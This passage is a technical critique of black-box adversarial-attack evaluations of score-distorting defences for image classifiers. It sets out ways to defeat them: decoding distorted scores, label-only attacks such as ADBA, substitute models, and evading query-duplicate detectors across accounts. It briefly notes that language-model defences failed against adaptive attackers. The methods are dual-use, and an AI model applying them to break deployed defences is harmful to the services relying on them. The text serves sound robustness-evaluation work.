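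This argument is algebra on idealised maps, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests it. If the decoding worked perfectly, a greedy Square Attack would accept the same images as it does on the undefended model. WideResNet-50 with DLD would then keep 1.6% accuracy, instead of the 60.9% it kept against annealing. An evaluator could easily test this by adding a few lines of decoding between the defended model and the attack, using the same random seed as in the undefended run, and comparing the two runs image by image.

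### What could spoil the decoding

Suppose the interface rounds probabilities to four decimal places, two classes hold nearly all the probability, and DLD produces an observed loss of 7.5. The runner-up's probability is then 0.00055, which rounds to 0.0006, so the attacker can tell only that the true loss is between about 7.0 and 7.5. Above an observed loss of about 9.9, the runner-up's probability rounds to zero and the attacker learns almost nothing. But within the lowest interval, the decoded loss is accurate to about 0.03. Rounding would therefore hinder an attack on a very confident prediction much more at the start than at the end.

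**Calibration.** AAA's optimiser makes the loss less accurate whenever doing so improves its weighted confidence term by more. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, raising the margin slightly improves that term by 5c(1 − c) times the increase, where c is the top class's probability. The improvement outweighs the lost accuracy until c reaches about 72%, at an observed loss of about 0.96. In this simplified case, every true loss from about 5.04 to 6 would produce roughly the same output, so no formula could distinguish them. The attacker would have to cross that band without guidance, but could decode the rest of the interval.

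The calibration might also help the attacker. An accurate confidence falls as the image gets closer to a change of label, so the attacker could follow the confidence instead of the margin. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on adversarially trained models with AAA-linear added. They changed Square Attack's objective from the margin to cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the original class. This helped the attack only slightly in these runs. After 2,500 queries, accuracy was 82.57% on CIFAR-10, against 82.92% with the margin, and 58.01% on ImageNet, against 59.73%.

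**Hidden settings.** A defender could keep τ and h secret, but an attacker could probably estimate them. Suppose two nearly identical images have true losses of 4 and 3.9, which DLD returns as 0.6 and 4.53. With the right settings, the decoded losses differ by 0.1. If the attacker wrongly guesses h = 0.4, the decoded losses are 4.5 and 3.55, an implausibly large difference for such similar images. The attacker could record the answers along one path of tiny changes, then try thousands of combinations of τ and h without sending another query. For secrecy to help, the defender would need settings that are hard to estimate, perhaps derived separately for each image from a secret key, and that version would need its own tests.

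DLD may also leak information that an attacker can use without knowing τ or h. Fu and colleagues' implementation changes only the score of the highest-scoring class. If the interface returns logits, the scores for "fox" and "dog" are therefore exact, and an attacker perturbing the cat photograph could keep every proposal that raises the fox score. The margin might not shrink, because the cat score might rise too, but the defence doesn't distort the fox score. An evaluator should try this attack before relying on DLD with an interface that returns logits.

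### Defences that are harder to invert

AAA-sine returns the same observed loss for several true losses. With the original settings, an observed loss of 3 could come from a true loss of 0.59, 3 or 5.41. The attacker can still identify which interval the true loss is in, because the highest peak in each interval stays just below the start of the next, but can't identify its position within the interval from one answer.

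An attacker who already knows the current image's true loss can often work out the next one. The three candidates above are about 2.4 apart, so if a small square changes the loss by much less than that, only one of them is plausible. This fails at the turning points. Near the trough at 4.28, an observed loss of 0.5 could mean a true loss of 3.90 or 4.65, and a single small step could lead to either. The attacker would have to continue to the next peak and use its height to tell which was right. The attacker is also uncertain of the clean image's true loss at the start.

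AAA-sine might therefore hold up better than DLD against an attacker who knows the formulas, although it did much worse against the reverse tactic. A ranking of defences can depend on how much the evaluator lets the attacker know.

GCD has no fixed curve to invert, because its change to the scores depends on the model's Jacobian at each image, which an outsider can't compute. Javeri and colleagues tested GCD against averaging, which succeeded on 24.0% of images with ViT-B/16, and against the Pendulum attack, which succeeded on 30.1%. Neither attack uses knowledge of GCD. An informed attacker might estimate the Jacobian on a substitute model and correct for the expected distortion. Until somebody tries this, GCD's results apply to attackers who don't know how it works.

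### Attacks that use only the label

A label-only attack avoids misleading scores because it uses only the model's predicted label. The classic version starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, often one that looks nothing like the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. In *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models* (2021), Li, Ji and colleagues combine a step towards the original with a random step. They favour random directions similar to those that kept the wrong label and opposite to those that lost it. To avoid getting stuck, they also accept steps that move the image further from the original, which some earlier attacks rejected.

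The acceptance rule in label-only attacks checks only the label. AAA, DLD, GCD and random logit scaling all preserve the label, so with the same seed the attack should proceed exactly as it would on the undefended model. The papers on AAA, DLD and random scaling acknowledge that label-only attacks are outside their defences' scope. Noise added to the input, by contrast, can flip labels near the boundary between two classes, where these attacks make many of their queries.

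Chen and colleagues justify leaving these attacks out by their cost. They tested RamBo, a label-only attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 model with 2,500 queries. The table compares the accuracy it left with the accuracy that Square Attack left on the same model with AAA-linear:

| ℓ2 budget | RamBo, no defence | Square Attack, AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78% | 92.63% |
| 1.0 | 94.74% | 90.01% |
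| 1.5 | 94.10% | 82.38% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 63.46% |

Chen and colleagues point to the results up to a budget of 1.5, where RamBo achieves almost nothing. But at a budget of 2.5, RamBo, which ignores the scores, would leave about 10% accuracy, compared with 63% for the standard score-based attack. RamBo's figures should also hold with the defence in place, because AAA hardly ever changes a label.

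Label-only attacks also now need far fewer queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) searches for a pattern of increases and decreases across all the colour values that changes the label at a small enough strength. The attack starts by increasing every value at full strength. It then repeatedly creates two new patterns to compare, each by flipping the signs in a different block of the current pattern, and uses smaller blocks as it goes on.

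An older attack of this kind, RayS, measures the strength that each pattern needs by binary search, at about 10 queries per pattern. Wang and colleagues only find out which of two patterns needs less strength. They try both at the same strength, and if only one changes the label, that one is better. If both change it, the researchers lower the strength, and if neither does, they raise it. The best strength to try is the median of the strengths that patterns typically need. Two independent patterns then fall on opposite sides of it half of the time, so a comparison takes two rounds on average, or four queries. In their experiments, it took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

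These are their results on an undefended ResNet-50, with ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries:

| Label-only attack | Success rate | Median queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 1,387 | 2,097 |
| HSJA | 12.7% | 401 | 1,220 |
| SignOPT | 22.5% | 1,727 | 3,042 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 721 | 1,244 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 273 | 686 |

On the other five models tested, ADBA-md needed a median of between 115 and 188 queries, depending on the model, and succeeded on at least 99.7% of images. Even when limited to 1,000 queries, it succeeded on about 90%.

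The gap in query counts between label-only and score-based attacks is now much smaller than it was. Dashtbani and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that label-only attacks need thousands of queries where score-based attacks need dozens, which was true of the older attacks. In their own tests on an undefended ResNet-50, Square Attack needed 74 queries on average. With the same perturbation and query budgets, the label-only attack ADBA-md needs about nine times as many. This ratio roughly limits the extra work that a label-preserving defence can impose on an attacker who is willing to switch to label-only attacks.

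The effect on reported robustness could be large. With the wider range of scaling factors, Dashtbani and colleagues held the strongest of five score-based attacks on that ResNet-50 to a success rate of 56.9%. Random scaling never changes the label, so ADBA-md should succeed on nearly every image. The two papers used different samples of images, and neither tested this combination, but the estimate doesn't depend on how the attacker handles the distorted scores. The same reasoning applies to DLD. Fu and colleagues allowed 2,500 queries at the same perturbation budget, and most ADBA-md runs need far fewer. However, they used different models, and MaxViT-T in particular may be harder to attack, so an evaluator should run the label-only attack on the model being tested. One run per model is enough, because the result is the same for every defence that leaves all the labels unchanged.

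### Attacks through a substitute model

An attacker can also move much of the search to a substitute model. In a pure transfer attack, they compute an adversarial image from the substitute's gradients and send it to the target. This may take just one query, and a defence that preserves the label can't affect the outcome. Success depends on how similar the two models are, so the attacker usually needs suitable training data.

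QueryNet, an earlier attack by four of AAA's six designers, combines a substitute with queries. It trains three substitute models to imitate the target, using a large number of test images. Chen and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These are the accuracies it left, compared with Square Attack:

| Attack | No defence, 100 / 2,500 queries | AAA-linear, 100 / 2,500 queries |
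|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 39.38% / 0.09% | 81.36% / 80.59% |
| QueryNet | 13.50% / 0.03% | 50.01% / 49.63% |

After 2,500 queries against AAA-linear, the model's accuracy was 31 points lower under QueryNet than under Square Attack, even though QueryNet hadn't been adapted to the defence. QueryNet made nearly all of its progress in the first 100 queries. Its substitute models probably provide good early candidates, after which the distorted scores trap the search as usual. If so, adding the reverse tactic to QueryNet should help a great deal, but Chen and colleagues didn't try it.

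They see the result as a success for AAA because none of the other defences they compared did as well against QueryNet. That is fair as a comparison, but a model that misclassifies half its test images under attack is not secure. An attacker could also avoid training the substitutes on misleading scores by using only the returned labels or, for AAA-linear, by decoding the scores first.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

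All the query attacks described here send many closely related images. A service can look for this pattern by storing a compact fingerprint of each query and comparing each new one with recent queries. If one account sends too many near-duplicates, the service can refuse to answer or close the account.

Fu and colleagues treat such detectors largely as a separate subject, but note that they force attackers to use fewer queries. Some of the attacks above would be easy for these detectors to catch. Averaging sends the same image repeatedly, which Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model allows without restriction. Late in a run, Square Attack's proposals differ from the current image by one tiny square. ADBA tries the same pattern at several strengths.

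Detection could therefore make a score-altering defence more effective. If a service closed an account after 50 similar queries, an attacker using the reverse tactic with a threshold of 23 could stall only twice per account. Detection would hinder decoding less, because each decoded answer is as useful as one from the undefended model.

Attackers can adapt to the detector too. They can spread their queries over many accounts, take larger steps, or slightly crop, rotate or recolour each image so that its fingerprint changes. They can also learn from refusals how different two queries must be to avoid detection. In adaptive tests, attackers have used such methods to get past several of these detectors and recovered much of the success they had without a detector. The service can't simply tighten its threshold, because honest customers also send similar images, such as successive frames of a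 video.

An evaluator who tests a detector should therefore count the accounts an attack uses and the refusals it receives, as well as its queries. Spreading queries over accounts may be easy for an attacker if new accounts are free, but much harder if each one requires a payment or an identity check.

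## Stating a robustness claim for the worst attacker

An attack that changes an image's label proves that the defence doesn't protect that image, but if the attack fails, another might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy the defence would keep against the strongest attacker, and further attacks can lower this limit but not raise it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that most of the language-model defences they tested also failed once attackers adapted to them.

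A robustness claim about AAA, DLD or any other defence that preserves the label makes sense only if it defines "the strongest attacker" by a query budget and a level of knowledge about the defence. These defences don't remove any adversarial images, so an attacker with unlimited queries could keep trying images until one worked.

### Combining the tactics image by image

Fu and colleagues take the lowest average among their four tactics as a defence's worst case. For DLD on WideResNet-50, the averages are 72.3% with the greedy rule, 64.8% with the fixed rate, 60.9% with annealing and 71.9% with the reverse tactic, so they report 60.9%. That figure is right for an attacker who uses one tactic on every image, but an attacker can also try a second tactic on the images where the first failed.

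The per-example worst case counts an image as broken if any of the tactics breaks it. Let c_a(x_i) be 1 if the image x_i keeps its label under tactic a, and 0 if it doesn't. For N images, the two measures are

$$\text{lowest average} = \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_a(x_i), \qquad \text{per-example} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a c_a(x_i).$$

The per-example figure is never higher than the lowest average. If the greedy rule breaks two images out of four and annealing breaks one of the other two, the lowest average is 50%, but the per-example figure is 25%. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes a way of combining attacks like this, warns that the worst single attack can understate the true error rate by almost 100 percentage points. For example, if 100 attacks each broke a different 1% of the images, accuracy would be 99% under any single attack but 0% under all of them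 combined.

The published averages limit where the per-example figure can lie. If annealing broke every image that the other tactics broke, the figure for WideResNet-50 would be 60.9%. If the tactics had as few images in common as possible, it would be much lower. The four tactics broke 27.7%, 35.2%, 39.1% and 28.1% of the images, which adds up to 130.1%. That is enough to cover every image, so the per-example accuracy could be zero. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other models under ℓ∞:

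| Model with DLD | Sum of the four shares broken | Possible per-example accuracy | If the tactics were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 130.1% | 0% to 60.9% | 20.5% |
| RegNet-Y | 110.2% | 0% to 66.3% | 27.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 52.5% | 47.5% to 81.4% | 56.7% |

The real figures are probably higher than those in the last column, because an image near the decision boundary is easy for every tactic to break. Fu and colleagues also used the same random seed for every tactic, so all four probably started from the same stripes, and an image that the stripes alone break counts for all of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends per-example reporting, but notes that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same result in practice. That may be less true here, since the tactics search in different directions. Fu and colleagues' code is public, so anyone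 could rerun the four tactics and record which images each one breaks.

### Including the standard attack

Javeri and colleagues summarise their adaptive tests of GCD by the most successful single attack. On ViT-B/16, averaging ten answers succeeded on 24.04% of images and the Pendulum attack on 30.12%, so they report 30.12% for a worst-case adaptive attacker. They left out the standard Square Attack, which had succeeded on 33.83% of images in their main test of the same model. The maximum has to include it, because an attacker who knows adaptive tactics can still use the standard attack.

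The comparison is fair only if both tests used the same norm. Javeri and colleagues don't state the norm for the adaptive test, but it was almost certainly ℓ∞. Averaging can't help against a deterministic defence such as GCD, and it leaves room for only a tenth as many proposals, so it should do worse than the standard attack in the same norm. Against GCD, averaging succeeded on 24.04% of images, while the standard attack in the main test succeeded on 33.83% under ℓ∞ and 12.38% under ℓ2. Averaging therefore did worse than the standard attack under ℓ∞ but better than it under ℓ2. AAA-sine is also deterministic, and its results follow the same pattern, with 21.94% for averaging and, for the standard attack, 26.74% under ℓ∞ and 10.9% under ℓ2.

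With the standard attack included, the success rates are:

| Defence | Standard | Averaging | Pendulum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 26.74% | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| GCD | 33.83% | 24.04% | 30.12% | 33.83% |

GCD still does better than AAA-sine, but its lead shrinks from 10.4 points to 6.7. Its lead over random logit scaling could shrink from 6.1 points to as little as 2.4. That is the minimum because averaging alone succeeded on 36.19% of images against random scaling, and including the standard attack can only raise that figure.

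Even 33.83% is the success rate of an attacker who uses the same attack on every image. An attacker who tried all three on each image would succeed on 88% if the attacks broke entirely different images. Javeri and colleagues also ran SignHunter and Bandits against GCD under ℓ∞, with success rates of 21.44% and 21.94%. With these included, the published averages no longer rule out a combined success rate of 100%.

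### Counting the queries of several tactics

Finding the worst case for each example takes more queries than measuring average accuracy under a single tactic. If the attacker runs four tactics with 2,500 queries each, they use 10,000 queries on every image that survives all four. An evaluator who reports the combined accuracy with a budget of 2,500 assumes the attacker always guesses the right tactic in advance.

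The average number of queries is lower because the attacker stops at the first success. If an attacker of DLD on WideResNet-50 starts with annealing, 39.1% of the images need at most 2,500 queries and the rest need at most 10,000, so the average is at most about 7,070.

An evaluator can report the result honestly by stating the full budget of 10,000 queries. They should also give the best single tactic 10,000 queries, either in one long run or in four runs with different seeds. Otherwise, it isn't clear whether the variety of tactics or just the extra queries improved the attack.

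The other way is to keep the budget at 2,500 and divide it among the tactics. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) treats this division as an optimisation problem. Its method sets a total budget for a group of attacks and starts with no queries assigned. At each step, it considers giving each attack more queries and scores each option by how much closer it brings the group to the result of the whole pool, divided by the number of queries added. An equal division would have wasted queries, because some of the selected attacks needed only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000. Larger totals still helped. Under the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the groups matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

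Those numbers don't apply to an outsider, because Scionis and colleagues count backward passes, which compute gradients inside the model, as queries. The method does carry over, since an evaluator can use the tuning inputs to measure how many additional images each tactic breaks per query and assign the budget accordingly. Each way of dividing the budget needs its own runs and settings. For example, if annealing gets only 625 queries, Fu and colleagues' cooling factor leaves it at a temperature of 3.8 when it stops, so it would need to cool faster.

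### The claimed equilibrium

Fu and colleagues describe their results as a game in which the attacker chooses a tactic, the defender chooses a defence, and the accuracy decides who does better. They claim that DLD's lowest accuracy is the "global Nash equilibrium" of this game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Their ℓ∞ results for WideResNet-50 let us check the claim:

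| Tactic | RND, noise 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Fixed rate | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverse | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |

An attacker facing DLD should choose annealing, which leaves 60.9% accuracy. But a defender facing annealing would switch to AAA-linear, which raises accuracy to 61.9%. The attacker would then switch to the reverse tactic, which reduces it to 22.2%. The defender would go back to DLD, and the attacker would go back to annealing. One player always has a reason to change, so no pair of choices in the table is an equilibrium.

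This kind of game has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. Suppose the defender uses AAA-linear with probability q and DLD otherwise. Accuracy is then 60.9 + q percent under annealing and 71.9 − 49.7q percent under the reverse tactic. These are equal when q is about 0.22, so even on Fu and colleagues' own figures, the equilibrium defence is a mixture of DLD and AAA-linear, with an accuracy of 61.1%. At this equilibrium, the attacker uses annealing about 98% of the time and the reverse tactic otherwise.

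The gap between 61.9% and 60.9% is only ten images, which could easily be chance. But AAA-linear also beat DLD against annealing on the other two models and in all three ℓ2 tests, by between 0.8 and 2.2 points. The six tests aren't independent, because they share the same three models, but none of them supports the equilibrium claim. The small differences are also weak evidence about either defence, because annealing leaves 58.1% accuracy on WideResNet-50 with no defence.

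A company usually deploys one defence and attackers then respond to it, so the equilibrium matters less than it may seem. The defender's best choice is the defence whose worst result is highest. This supports a weaker claim, that among the defences Fu and colleagues tested, DLD kept the most accuracy against the most damaging of four acceptance rules in Square Attack. It led the next best defence, RND at the higher noise level, by 8 to 19 points across the three models and two norms. RND's own classification errors account for up to 4 of those points.

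In the abstract, Fu and colleagues write that DLD outperforms earlier defences "even under worst-case adaptive attacks". Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that DLD outperforms them against the four tactics tested. None of these tactics decodes the scores or relies on the label alone, so an attacker who did either could change how the defences rank.

The ranking could also change at another perturbation budget, ε. Scionis and colleagues ranked published defences with AutoAttack and found that moving ε away from its usual value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models by at least two under ℓ∞. An evaluator should therefore plot accuracy against ε before calling one defence more robust than another. Scionis and colleagues get the whole curve from attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Square Attack uses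 nearly the full budget from the start, so it needs a separate run for each ε.

### Sampling error and paired tests

A test on 1,000 images estimates what would happen on all the images of the same kind. If the accuracy is p and there are N images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For an accuracy of 60.9% on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 3 points either way, from 58% to 64%. Halving its width would take 4,000 images. The interval accounts only for the choice of images, not for how much further a better tactic would lower the accuracy.

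When two defences face the same tactic on the same images, the evaluator can compare them more precisely with a paired test. Images that both defences protect, or that both lose, tell us nothing about which is better. Let n₁ be the number of images broken only with the first defence, and n₂ the number broken only with the second. McNemar's test calculates

$$z = \frac{n_1-n_2}{\sqrt{n_1+n_2}},$$

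and chance alone would produce a value beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

For AAA-linear and DLD under annealing, the difference n₁ − n₂ is ten images. If 100 images had different outcomes under the two defences, z would be 1, which could easily be due to chance. The difference would be significant only if at most 26 images did, which is unlikely because annealing relies so much on random choices. Under the reverse tactic, the two defences differ by 497 images, and z is above 15 no matter how the outcomes overlap.

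A paired test needs the result for each image, which averages don't provide. Without them, a reader can use the ordinary standard errors, which give a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference between two accuracies near 61%. This estimate is usually too large when the same images are easy for both attacks.

The claim also depends on which images were sampled. Fu and colleagues used only images that the undefended model classified correctly, so the 60.9% applies only to those images. If a model classified 80% of ordinary images correctly, its overall accuracy under the same attack would be about 49%.

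### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

Because attacks can only lower the estimate of robustness, a lower limit has to come from a proof. Fu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 looks like a candidate. For the random version of DLD, it limits a greedy search's chance of success to

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$$

even with unlimited queries. (Here ε limits the change in loss, and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) The theorem needs three assumptions:

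1. Within the perturbation budget, if two images are at most a distance r apart, the score of every class differs by less than ε/2 between them. The margin loss then differs by less than ε.
2. The candidate generator never moves an image further than r in one step.
3. The clean image has a true loss of at least τ.

The proof follows the search through the lowest interval. Each accepted image lowers the true loss by less than ε, so the search must accept at least ⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋ images in this interval before it can reach the label change in one step. All of these images must be on the upper branch, because an image on the lower branch traps the search while the label change is more than one step away. Each image is on the upper branch with probability p, and multiplying these probabilities gives the bound.

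The test results show that the bound must be weak in practice. The standard Square Attack broke 29.8% of the images on WideResNet-50 with random DLD. With p = 0.5 and an exponent of 2, the bound would be 25%, and the result exceeds this by well more than sampling error. So for some images, either the exponent is at most 1 or the assumptions fail. With τ = 6, an exponent of at most 1 means that ε is above 2, so the theorem would have to allow for a single proposal changing the loss by more than 2 units.

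Fu and colleagues defend the first assumption by citing a method that can verify it, but don't report measuring r or ε on their three models. An evaluator could start by finding the largest change in true loss from a single proposal in the log, which is a lower bound on ε. If that bound alone makes the exponent 0 or 1, the theorem offers little or no protection.

Even if all its assumptions held, the theorem would cover only the greedy rule, not annealing, the fixed rate or decoding. It also covers the version of DLD that Fu and colleagues advise against because an attacker can beat it by repeating queries. They argue that the result carries over approximately to the deterministic version, since about half of its outputs fall on each branch. But the proof also needs each new image to land on a branch independently of the last. In the deterministic version, the true loss decides the branch,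 so two images with almost the same loss will usually land on the same one.

### Certified guarantees

A certified defence provides a lower limit that holds for every attacker within a perturbation budget. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. The model classifies many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the defence returns the most common class. If that class has a probability of at least p_A, which must be above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

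$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the ideal smoothed prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this result in 2019. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 1.16.

The guarantee holds for any acceptance rule and any number of queries, even if the attacker can read the model's parameters. The defender has to estimate p_A from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong, often 0.1%.

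The main drawbacks of randomized smoothing are computing time and small certified radii. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence would be only about 3.8σ. Fu and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 10 on ImageNet. To cover that, σ would have to be at least 2.6 for pixel values from 0 to 1, and that much noise would hide almost everything in the picture.

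AAA and DLD can't add a certificate of this kind, because they don't change which images the model misclassifies. On the undefended WideResNet-50, the greedy attack found adversarial images for 91.9% of the test images within an ℓ2 budget of 10, so a certificate at that budget could cover at most the remaining 8.1%, with or without DLD. RND adds noise to the input, as smoothing does, but the smoothing guarantee doesn't apply to it because it returns a single noisy answer instead of a majority vote.

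### A model claim and a reporting checklist

A good claim describes the attacker in enough detail for a reader to see who is left out. With invented figures, it might read:

> The test used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image in total. The attacker saw the logits and knew the defence's formula and settings, but not the model's parameters. The attacker ran Square Attack with four different acceptance rules, plus one decoding attack, using 2,000 queries for each of the five. At least one of them succeeded on 540 images, leaving an accuracy of 46% (95% sampling interval: 43% to 49%). The same attacks reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 1%. These figures are upper limits, and a stronger score-based attack could lower them. A separate label-only attack with 10,000 queries reduced the defended model's accuracy to 3%, so the defence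 does not protect against attackers who use only labels. The test did not include attacks that use a substitute model.

The full report should give:

- the norm, the perturbation budget and the total query budget per image, including repeated queries and restarts
- what the interface returns, and what the attacker knows about the defence and the model
- how the evaluator chose the images, and the defended model's accuracy on them without an attack
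- every tactic with its parameters, including the standard rule, and the inputs used for tuning
- the accuracy that each tactic leaves with and without the defence
- the per-example worst case, with the order of the tactics and the queries given to each
- the outcome for every image and the query at which each tactic first succeeded, so that others can add attacks and run paired tests
- the number of random seeds and the sampling interval
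- results at several perturbation budgets
- the assumptions behind any theorem, with measured values for the tested model
- the kinds of attack that the evaluator did not try
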